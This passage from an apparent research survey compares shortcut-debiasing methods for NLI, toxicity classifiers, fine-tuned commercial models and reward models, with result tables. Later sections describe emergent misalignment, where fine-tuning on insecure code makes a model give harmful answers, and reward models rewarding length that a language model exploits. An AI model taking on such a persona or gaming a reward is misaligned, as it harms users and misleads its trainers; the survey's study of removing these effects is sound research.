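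Accuracy varies with the random seed. If the scores of two methods each have a standard deviation of σ over n seeds, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With three seeds and σ = 4 points, a realistic value for PoE on HANS, the standard error is 3.3 points. Detecting a two-point difference requires a standard error of about one point, which would take 32 seeds per method.

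The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for the worst class were wrong.

### The 2026 comparison on NLI

The most recent broad comparison is in *UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with each method, using the same three seeds throughout. Most of the methods need to know the shortcuts, which Ravuru and Srivastava found automatically:

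1. GPT-4o reads unlabelled training pairs and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that checks whether a pair has the pattern.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If this clearly lowers the model's probability for the associated label, the model relies on the pattern.

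The ten patterns selected for MNLI included three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis much longer than the premise. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. GPT-4o's training data may well have included descriptions of these shortcuts, so rediscovering them doesn't show that the procedure would work on a new dataset.

PoE's bias-only model received only the presence or absence of each pattern. A second version also gave more weight to instances with rare combinations of a label and a pattern. DFR retrained the last layer on data with balanced patterns, and a variant retrained the whole model on such data. SCER regularises the model's internal representation and emphasises the worst group. LEACE erases the directions in the representation that correspond to the patterns, while JTT used no patterns.

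The table gives accuracies in percent, with standard deviations for HANS. The worst group on MNLI is the lowest-scoring of the negation groups.

| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | MNLI worst group, BERT | MNLI worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| PoE | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| PoE with group weights | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 73.2 | 77.0 |
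| JTT | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| DFR, last layer | no gain | no gain | 37.9 | 70.9 |
| DFR, whole model | 56.8 ± 3.5 | 76.7 ± 0.7 | 68.6 | 74.0 |
| SCER | 59.6 ± 2.9 | 75.3 ± 1.2 | 73.9 | 77.0 |
| LEACE | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 71.6 ± 5.4 | 35.2 | 71.3 |

PoE with group weights raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, far more than seed noise can explain, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. On HANS, it beat plain PoE by 1.2 points, which is well within the noise. Plain PoE beat JTT by 5.6 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, which is only suggestive with three seeds.

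PoE and JTT had almost the same average accuracy on the non-entailed pairs across the three parts of HANS, at 32.9% and 31.2%. PoE did better on lexical overlap, with 54.3% against 34.2%, though its three seeds ranged from 37.4% to 74.7%. JTT did better on subsequence, with 25.5% against 15.3%, and on constituent, with 34.0% against 29.0%.

Most of PoE's overall lead should therefore come from the entailed pairs. If the parts of HANS count equally, the overall scores imply that accuracy on these pairs fell from 99% with ERM to about 95% with PoE and 85% with JTT. But Ravuru and Srivastava report accuracy above 97% on these pairs for every method except LEACE, and that doesn't fit the overall scores.

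JTT raised BERT's out-of-distribution accuracy by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. It also lowered accuracy on SNLI, from 80.1% to 75.4% with BERT and from 84.3% to 81.9% with RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa's mistakes are harder cases, and that repeating them makes its existing weaknesses worse. Wrong labels could have a similar effect, since they make up a larger share of a better model's mistakes.

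Last-layer DFR did poorly on BERT, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues got slightly better worst-group accuracy on MNLI with DFR than Liu and colleagues did with JTT. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer to held-out data, while Ravuru and Srivastava fitted it to training pairs that the model had already learned. Ravuru and Srivastava's version also had to balance many patterns at once. The method was also unstable with its original settings. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% for the three seeds, so Ravuru and Srivastava used a different penalty for the main results.

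Relying less on the patterns did not guarantee a better score on HANS. Removing a pattern from a pair changed last-layer DFR's predictions 62% less than ERM's. For PoE, the change was 52% smaller than for ERM, with a standard deviation of 23 points. However, only PoE scored higher than ERM on HANS.

None of these methods made the models robust in general. On the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, BERT with PoE scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9%, all below the 33% expected from guessing, and SCER's scores were within 0.3 points of these. Ravuru and Srivastava also used the NLI models to classify news by topic without further training. On this task, JTT lowered BERT's accuracy from 66.8% to 54.2% (with a standard deviation of 15.8 points) but raised RoBERTa's from 57.6% to 66.5%. PoE lowered accuracy for both models.

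Much of the 12.6-point gain may make up for too little training. BERT trained for five epochs with an effective batch size of 1,024, which amounts to about 1,900 updates on MNLI. If each step is one update, training ended before the 2,000-step learning-rate warmup was complete. The BERT of Tu and colleagues received over 12,000 updates in a single epoch and scored 62.5% on HANS with ERM alone, only 2.5 points below the best PoE result in *UNMASK*.

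### The reverse ranking on CivilComments

On CivilComments, last-layer DFR had the best worst-group accuracy in *UNMASK* and PoE with group weights the worst of the debiasing methods:

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 0.7 |
| DFR, last layer | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 72.1 ± 0.3 |
| DFR, whole model | 67.0 ± 2.7 | 71.8 ± 1.7 |
| SCER | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 67.6 ± 0.9 |
| PoE | 66.0 ± 1.0 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
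| LEACE | 65.4 ± 0.9 | 64.6 ± 0.9 |
| PoE with group weights | 64.7 ± 1.0 | 61.8 ± 0.3 |

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the type of shortcut. Mentions of identities push predictions towards one class, "toxic", and BERT already separates the two classes well, so changing the last layer is enough. In NLI, the patterns are spread over three labels and involve the relation between two sentences, so a new last layer may not be able to correct them.

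The reversal also depends on which patterns the methods receive. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead used the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, PoE reached 69.3% with BERT and DFR reached 64.8% (standard deviation 6.9 points). All ten words were insults, and none named a demographic group.

A worst-group score can be a poor guide to overall performance, as PoE's results show. For all eight identities, PoE was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones with the *UNMASK* patterns than with simpler patterns. Averaged over the 16 groups, PoE's accuracy with the *UNMASK* patterns was 77.6%, almost the same as ERM's 77.7%. PoE had mainly moved errors between groups, which helps if the worst group matters most.

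### JTT from one study to the next

Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of the CivilComments comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments, too few for the second stage to converge. Liu and colleagues, who had reported 69.3% for JTT with the same kind of model, stopped training the reference model early, when it still labelled almost everything as non-toxic. About 11% of the training comments are toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic produces nearly four times as many mistakes as the BERT in *UNMASK* made. The reference model in *UNMASK* had probably trained for too long, so the exclusion is weak evidence against JTT itself.

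Five studies have compared JTT with their own ERM baseline on one or both text datasets. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Study | MNLI, ERM | MNLI, JTT | CivilComments, ERM | CivilComments, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 67.9 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 69.3 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 67.5 | 61.3 | 67.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 66.4 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 51.0 |
| Korakakis and colleagues | – | – | 63.5 | 69.9 |
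| *UNMASK* | 62.1 | 62.5 | – | – |

The row for Korakakis and colleagues comes from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025). It gives accuracy on minority groups, which may not match the 16-group measure exactly. Yang and colleagues used no group labels, even for tuning, which probably explains their low figure for JTT on CivilComments.

On MNLI, only the paper that introduced JTT reports a clear gain in worst-group accuracy over its own baseline. On CivilComments, the three studies other than Yang et al. all report a gain, but its size ranges from 6 to 12 points.

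### Earlier comparisons of several methods

Korakakis and colleagues ran eleven methods on BERT-base with five seeds. Their own method, InterpoLL, is also a dual-model method:

1. Train TinyBERT as the reference model and divide the training data into instances it gets right and instances it gets wrong.
2. Pair each instance it gets right with a random instance that has the same label and that it gets wrong.
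3. Mix the main model's representations of the two: z = (1 − λ) z_right + λ z_wrong, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5.
4. Train the main model to predict the shared label from z.

The mixture weakens the shortcut in the bias-aligned instance without discarding the instance. The method needs counterexamples within each class, so it could not work in the running example, where all the bias-aligned pairs are entailed and none of the bias-conflicting pairs are.

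The table gives accuracies in percent. The models for HANS trained on MNLI, those for FEVER-Symmetric on FEVER and those for PAWS on QQP.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 62.4 | 55.9 | 33.8 |
| PoE, known shortcut | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 71.9 | 62.4 | 52.7 |
| Weak reference model | 83.8 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 53.2 |
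| JTT | 84.1 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 52.5 |
| DFR | 84.4 | 72.3 | 62.7 | 53.5 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 64.1 | 52.9 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 |

The six established debiasing methods are within three points of one another on every test, although they need very different amounts of information and computation. JTT is two points ahead of PoE on HANS in this comparison but almost six points behind it in *UNMASK*. DFR, which is close to the top in this comparison, is no better than ERM in *UNMASK*. InterpoLL has a clear lead, but its inventors ran the comparison, and methods tend to do best when their inventors test them.

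After training on MNLI, the established methods scored between 61.9% and 63.1% on the stress tests, compared with 62.9% for ERM and 66.5% for InterpoLL. Korakakis and colleagues also used GLUE-X, a collection of datasets from other domains that does not target any particular shortcut. ERM averaged 69.3% on GLUE-X and InterpoLL averaged 72.4%. The weak reference model, an older method, averaged 69.5%, so its large gains on a challenge set came with almost no general improvement.

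Liu, Zheng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2020. Besides PoE, they tested weighting training instances using a bias-only model for word overlap. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 63.8% to 69.2% and on a test of antonyms and similar word relations by 1.4 points. But accuracy fell by up to 3.3 points on four other adversarial sets, and by an average of 1.2 points across four general NLI datasets.

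The best combination was an ensemble of three complete models, each trained with instance weights for a different shortcut. It scored 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, and its general average was 58.1%, about the same as ERM's 58.0%. However, the developer has to run all three models at test time, and an ensemble of ERM models might also have done better than a single ERM model.

Some of the adversarial sets also measure similar things. Across 30 runs of ten models, Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that scores on HANS correlated more closely with two other tests that compare the two sentences in each example than with the rest. Success on several related tests is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness than success on the same number of unrelated tests.

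### Balancing the data without a reference model

A second model is worth training only if it does better than simple balancing. Idrissi and colleagues tested four simple methods. Each balances either the classes or the groups, either by sampling rare instances more often or by discarding common ones. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent over five runs, with settings chosen on group-labeled validation data.

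| Method | Group labels in training | MNLI | CivilComments | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 67.6 | 61.3 | 39 |
| JTT | No | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74 |
| Classes balanced by sampling | No | 68.0 | 67.5 | 39 |
| Classes balanced by discarding | No | 64.9 | 51.2 | 19 |
| Groups balanced by sampling | Yes | 69.6 | 72.0 | 33 |
| Groups balanced by discarding | Yes | 68.9 | 71.8 | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0 | 69.9 | 39 |

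The times are medians that also cover the two image datasets. Sampling the classes equally matched JTT on CivilComments in about half the time, as expected if JTT's error set is mostly toxic comments. The method was sensitive to its settings, though. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% among its five best combinations.

On MNLI, class balancing can't help because the classes are already equal, and group DRO was the only method with a large gain. Idrissi and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the shortcut applies, since only about 7% of the training pairs have one of the negation words in the hypothesis. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs, so cutting all six groups to that size leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 4%, and losing that much data cancels out most of the benefit. Group DRO can correct a mild shortcut without discarding data because it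 adjusts the groups' weights during training.

Yang and colleagues found much the same when tuning without group labels. On MNLI, none of the 16 alternatives with listed results beat ERM by more than 0.4 points. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer on class-balanced data gave 67.8%, against 63.2% for ERM. Averaged over all 12 datasets, it gave 66.1%, against 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT and 52.9% for LfF.

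### How much comes from pretraining

In *UNMASK*, replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised ERM's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 74.5%, without any debiasing. RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as BERT-base but learned from about ten times as much text. The 22-point difference probably overstates the effect of that text, because RoBERTa also received more than twice as many updates in fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned all their models for the same number of epochs and report these accuracies:

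| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Switching from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base raised accuracy by 11.6 points on HANS and 2.9 on MNLI. Most debiasing methods gain less on HANS and lose accuracy on MNLI. The benefit of switching models is also broader, since in tests by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, RoBERTa-base did better than BERT-base on all seven adversarial measures and raised the average on the general datasets from 58.0 to 62.0.

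Tu and colleagues tested whether pretraining teaches a model enough about language to handle cases absent from fine-tuning by deleting counterexamples to the overlap rule. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, more than the 261 that McCoy and colleagues had found. They then sorted all non-entailed pairs by overlap and deleted more and more of them, starting with those with the highest overlap.

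Accuracy on HANS fell steeply. Once 6.4% of the training data had been deleted in this way, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, like the models without pretraining, though RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others. Deleting the same number of random pairs did no harm. Pretraining therefore helps a model learn from a few counterexamples, but the model still needs them in its training data.

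The same mechanism explains why longer fine-tuning helps. The training loss on high-overlap non-entailed pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, and accuracy on such pairs in the development data levelled off around epoch 10, about five epochs later than accuracy on all pairs. Tu and colleagues conclude that ID accuracy alone is not enough to decide when to stop training. Giving the counterexamples more weight may have some of the same effect as extra epochs, so a debiasing method should be compared with an ERM baseline that has trained long enough.

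Pretraining improved accuracy on PAWS only slightly, although QQP contains 247 non-duplicate pairs with identical words. PAWS sentences are more complex than those in HANS and longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 pairs from each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The counterexamples in QQP are probably too few for models to learn such distinctions.

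Debiasing helps more in that case. In the comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, every method raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS by at least 17 points. Some of this gain may come from the models answering "not duplicate" more often, as it did for PoE in the experiments of Utama and colleagues. Larger models also improved, with InterpoLL raising the accuracy of T5 with 3 billion parameters from 51.2% under ERM to 65.1% on PAWS, and from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS.

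A stronger pretrained model can even do worse when the shortcut is an association between demographic groups and toxicity. In *UNMASK*, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy with ERM on CivilComments was 3.3 points below BERT's. Knowing grammar better helps a model tell who paid whom, but it doesn't correct an association in the training labels.

### The methods side by side

The changes below are in percentage points relative to ERM in the same study, so rows from different studies are only roughly comparable. The last row compares two pretrained models, both trained with ERM. "Worst group" refers to CivilComments unless the row names MNLI.

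| Method | What must be known in advance | Extra cost | ID change | OOD or worst-group change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE, bias-only model | The shortcut | A small model | MNLI −0.9 | HANS +11.4 | *UNMASK* |
| The same, rerun | The shortcut | A small model | MNLI −0.6 | HANS +0.8 | Modarressi and colleagues |
| Instance weights | The shortcut | A small model | MNLI +0.7 | HANS +5.4 | Liu, Zheng and colleagues |
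| Confidence regularisation | The shortcut | A small model and a full-size teacher | MNLI −0.2 | HANS +9.5 | Korakakis and colleagues |
| Weak reference model | That the shortcut is easy to learn | A small model | MNLI −1.1 | HANS +9.4 | Korakakis and colleagues |
| LfF | Group labels for tuning | A second model alongside the first | MNLI −1.6 | MNLI worst group +2.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| JTT | Group labels for tuning | A second training run | MNLI −0.8 | HANS +9.4 | Korakakis and colleagues |
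| Second round on forgotten instances | That the shortcut is easy to learn | A small model and three short epochs | MNLI −1.3 | HANS +7.6 | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues |
| FTFT with ELECTRA-Base | OOD data for early stopping | None: about 20% less compute | MNLI −1.2 | Adversarial NLI +0.9 to +2.3 | Du and colleagues |
| InterpoLL | That the shortcut is easy to learn | A small model | MNLI −0.3 | HANS +13.2 | Korakakis and colleagues |
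| DFR, last layer | Shortcut patterns or group labels | A new last layer | CivilComments −1.6 | Worst group +12.9 | *UNMASK* |
| Balanced classes | Group labels for tuning | None | – | Worst group +6.2 | Idrissi and colleagues |
| Balanced groups | Group labels for all data | None | – | Worst group +10.7 | Idrissi and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base instead of BERT-base | Nothing | More pretraining | MNLI +2.9 | HANS +11.6 | Tu and colleagues |

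## Generative language models and reward models

Most of the experiments so far used encoders such as BERT, which turn a text into label probabilities. Developers now often fine-tune generative language models instead, and many commercial models can be fine-tuned only through the provider's interface. A developer uploads training data and receives a fine-tuned model, but can't change the loss or retrain a single layer on its own. That rules out a product of experts, but the developer can still use a reference model to help choose the data.

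### Fine-tuning commercial models on 10,000 instances

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this with the commercial models GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 SNLI pairs, which cost about $5 for GPT-4o-mini, and compared them with encoders trained on all 550,000 pairs.

They classed six of their eleven OOD test sets as challenging because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them. These are the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, WANLI (built from difficult examples), COPA-NLI (choosing the more likely of two causes or effects) and INLI-I (hypotheses that the premise implies without stating). The standard sets include MNLI, FEVER and SciTail. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

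| Model | Training pairs | SNLI | Challenging OOD | Standard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-base | 550,000 | 92.6 | 42.0 | 76.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
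| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini and Gemini much better on SNLI but clearly worse on the challenging sets. Gemini's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 75.8% on COPA-NLI and from 85.1% to 58.8% on INLI-I.

Shortcuts learned from SNLI are only one possible cause of the drop in scores. Before fine-tuning, the models saw three worked examples and reasoned in writing, whereas afterward they gave the label directly, so some of the drop may come from losing the reasoning. The amount of training data made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.7% on the challenging sets after 5,000 pairs and 59.6% after 20,000.

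Stacey and colleagues conclude that small encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. With less than 2% of the data, every generative model beat the best encoder by more than ten points on the challenging sets. The case is weaker on the standard sets, where GPT-4o-mini and DeBERTa-large were level. Adversarial NLI also puts encoders at a disadvantage, since it targets BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers acknowledge that the commercial models may have been trained on some of the test data and that encoders are still useful where only in-distribution accuracy matters. Even so, a method that corrects BERT's weaknesses may have little to correct in a larger model, so its gains on BERT don't show whether it is worth using now.

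### Choosing instances by mistakes or by uncertainty

To reduce the loss, Stacey and colleagues kept the budget at 10,000 pairs and changed which pairs it contained:

1. Fine-tune a reference model on 10,000 random SNLI pairs.
2. Run it on another 10,000 pairs.
3. Select up to 500 of these for each label, and swap them for random pairs with the same label in the original set.
4. Fine-tune the main model on the new set of 10,000.

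One version selects pairs that the reference model misclassifies, as JTT does. Another selects those with the highest entropy, where the reference model is least sure of its answer. A third uses the original GPT-4o-mini, rather than a fine-tuned reference model, to rate each pair's difficulty from 1 to 10. The researchers also combined three hypotheses about the same premise into one and had GPT-4o-mini write new pairs.

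One researcher then checked 50 pairs from most of these selections, rated their difficulty and noted labels that seemed wrong. The last two columns give GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in percent after fine-tuning.

| Pairs added | Difficulty (1–10) | Labels judged wrong (%) | Challenging OOD | Standard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 4 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Misclassified | 5.92 | 54 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
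| Most uncertain | 5.26 | 24 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Rated most difficult | 4.44 | 16 | 60.5 | 79.9 |
| Three hypotheses joined | – | – | 60.8 | 78.9 |
| Machine-written, short | 3.40 | 4 | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Machine-written, long and complex | 4.52 | 12 | 60.9 | 82.2 |

More than half of the misclassified pairs seemed to have a wrong label. This is likely with a good reference model. The model gets about 7.5% of SNLI test pairs wrong, and about 4% of the training labels are wrong. If its predictions differ from most of the wrong labels, those labels account for roughly half of its apparent mistakes. JTT's weaker reference model on MNLI made far more mistakes, so more of them could be useful counterexamples.

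But the error rates exaggerate the difference between the two selections. If the reference model misclassified 7.5% of the 10,000 candidates, it would flag about 750, of which some 400 would have wrong labels. The uncertainty method can always fill its quota of 1,500, of which about 360 would have wrong labels. Both methods would then add a similar number of wrong labels, but the uncertainty method would add about 1,140 sound pairs instead of 350. Its advantage may come as much from the extra sound pairs as from cleaner labels.

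Selecting pairs by uncertainty raised accuracy on the challenging sets slightly, from 59.6% to 60.5% over 20 random seeds, a statistically significant gain. Nearly 80% of the gain came from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose by 4.4 points. No other challenging set improved by more than 0.8 points. Restricting the selection to uncertain pairs that the reference model got right removed the benefit (59.5%), so the useful pairs were probably among those it got wrong.

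With MNLI as the training set, selecting instances by uncertainty improved results on the challenging sets by 1.4 points. On seven mathematics tests, it raised average accuracy from 19.1% to 19.9%, but only when the selected problems replaced half of the training data.

Machine-written pairs helped more on the standard sets. Stacey and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label each new pair eight times and kept only the pairs that got the same label every time. Short pairs raised standard accuracy by 3.7 points, but they were too simple to help on the challenging sets. Pairs with four-sentence premises and hypotheses that drew on more than one of those sentences improved average accuracy on both the standard and the challenging sets. The same method raised Gemini's accuracy on the challenging sets from 65.9% to 68.7% but lowered Command R's from 59.5% to 58.2%.

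With every selection, the fine-tuned models still scored lower on the challenging sets than the original GPT-4o-mini (64.8%) and the original Gemini (76.9%). A developer who expects varied inputs should therefore compare any fine-tuned model with the original before deploying it.

### Reading an unwanted factor from the weights

A reference model's mistakes can't be used to flag biased instances if every training instance has the same unwanted trait. This can happen when a model learns to write free text. In emergent misalignment, for example, developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, and it also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan et al., 2026) attributes this to a malicious persona that runs through the whole training set. The data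 don't determine whether the model should learn the task, the persona or both.

Their method, GRASP, looks for the persona in the weights of a first fine-tuned model. The change ΔW that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix can be written as a sum, its singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output. The singular values σ measure the strength of the terms and fall from left to right. GRASP then works as follows:

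1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each matrix that LoRA changed, keep the strongest pair of patterns, u₁ and v₁, and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Start again from the pretrained model. At each step, remove from the gradient g the part that links these two patterns: g ← g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ.

Suppose u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0) and the gradient has the rows (5, 1) and (2, 3). Step 3 changes only the 5, setting it to 0. The corresponding pretrained weight doesn't change, so the model can still use that link as it did before. In contrast, methods that erase a concept from the model's internal activations remove legitimate uses of it too.

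The first fine-tuned model plays the part of a reference model, but it does not judge individual instances. GRASP instead needs the strongest direction to be the unwanted one, which follows from three assumptions. Every instance must push the persona in the same direction. The task must be varied, so that its own push is spread over r roughly equal directions. And the persona's average push S must be much larger than the task's push T, on the argument that the persona surprises the pretrained model more. Under these assumptions, the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least

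1 − 2T / (S√r)

minus a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. If S is four times T and the task has 25 directions, the bound is 0.9. If S equals T and the task has four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter coding model that they trained to write insecure code. They collected 800 answers to eight general questions and counted the misaligned ones, among all answers and among coherent answers only. The last column is the share of held-out coding tasks on which the model wrote insecure code. CAFT, an earlier method, needs someone to identify concepts, which it then removes from the activations during fine-tuning.

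| Method | Misaligned, coherent only (%) | Misaligned, all (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| GRASP with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| GRASP with a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
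| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP removed all the misalignment this test could detect and kept nearly all of the task performance. The direction it found without labels also worked better than one computed from answers a judge had marked as aligned or misaligned. With the labelled direction, misalignment returned in the second epoch. But the test is narrow, with only eight questions, and even if the 800 answers were independent, finding no misaligned ones would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

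The effect was similar on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers fell from 2.5% to 0.6% (about 20 answers to about five), and the model followed the medical training style as closely as before. Erasing the same direction at test time lowered the rate to 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of the 800 requests and followed the training style much less closely.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small model on 3,407 Reddit posts about finance, 70% of them right-leaning. Its probability of giving a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.40 with GRASP. A judge rated the content of its financial advice at 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 after fine-tuning with GRASP, so it would have been best not to use this training set.

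Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose these datasets because the assumptions seemed plausible for this kind of data. On a narrow task with a weak shortcut, the strongest direction could represent the task itself, and GRASP would then prevent the model from learning what the developer wants it to learn. The researchers suggest inspecting the direction before removing it, which again requires someone to recognise the unwanted factor.

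### Removing the weakest directions instead

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, use the same decomposition but delete the weakest terms of ΔW instead of the strongest. They fine-tune all the weights of a model once and need no second training run. They test this on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER with three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measure the gap in accuracy between groups where the shortcut works and groups where it fails.

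In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, some level of truncation narrowed the gap by 23 to 68% while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The best results came from keeping 5 to 20% of the terms. Keeping the weakest terms made accuracy collapse before the gap closed, and keeping random terms gave results in between. LoRA updates with a similar number of terms did not both narrow the gap and match the accuracy of full fine-tuning, so a small update is not enough by itself.

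Sun and Troitskii call the method label-free. Truncation itself needs no labels, but they chose the best truncation level in each case by the size of the gap, which they could measure only with group labels. A developer without them would have to guess how much to delete.

Part of the benefit may also come from undoing the fine-tuning. In a control experiment, a marker in front of film reviews perfectly predicted the negative label. On balanced test data, the fine-tuned model was right only 51% of the time. Accuracy rose towards 87% as the researchers deleted more of the update, because the original model already scored 88%. They acknowledge that results on the natural datasets could mix this effect with the selective removal of shortcuts, and leave separating the two to future work.

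GRASP finds the unwanted factor in the strongest direction, while truncation appears to find it among the weakest. The data may explain the difference. A persona that affects every training instance pushes the weights the same way each time, so it should end up among the strongest directions. A shortcut such as negation occurs in a small part of the data and is sometimes wrong, so its push is weaker and less consistent. The training methods also differ, since GRASP is applied to a LoRA update and truncation to full fine-tuning. Neither paper tests its method on the other's kind of problem. Truncation would probably fail to remove a dominant persona, and GRASP would probably fail to remove a weak shortcut, so a developer needs some idea of the unwanted factor before choosing between them.

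### Why length is a shortcut for reward models

Many developers train generative language models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A shortcut that the reward model learns can therefore affect the language model's responses in general.

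A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the human choice. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier measurements that people chose the longer response in 56 to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. If the share is 60% and a reward model's only input is which response is longer, it minimises its loss by giving the longer one an extra reward of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and ranks 40% of the pairs incorrectly. Reinforcement learning makes this small advantage matter much more, because the language model can get the extra reward on every prompt by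 writing more.

People often want detail, and a thorough answer takes more words. The correct correlation between length and reward may therefore not be zero.

### A product of experts for rewards

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied PoE to this problem. Their main expert is a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and their bias-only expert has 560 million parameters. Both train at the same time on the combined reward

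r̂(x, y) = softmax(log r_main(x, y) + log r_bias(x, y))

The logarithms require positive outputs. If each expert instead gives a preference probability for a pair of responses, multiplying and renormalising these probabilities is equivalent to adding the experts' reward differences inside σ. As in classification, training the main expert on a preference that the bias-only expert already predicts then reduces the loss only slightly.

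The bias-only expert reads the whole text rather than receiving its length as a number. Shen and colleagues add random noise to the word embeddings to obscure the meaning, and train this expert with a higher learning rate. They expect a small model to learn length and little else under these conditions. After training, they discard the bias-only expert and use only the main expert to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

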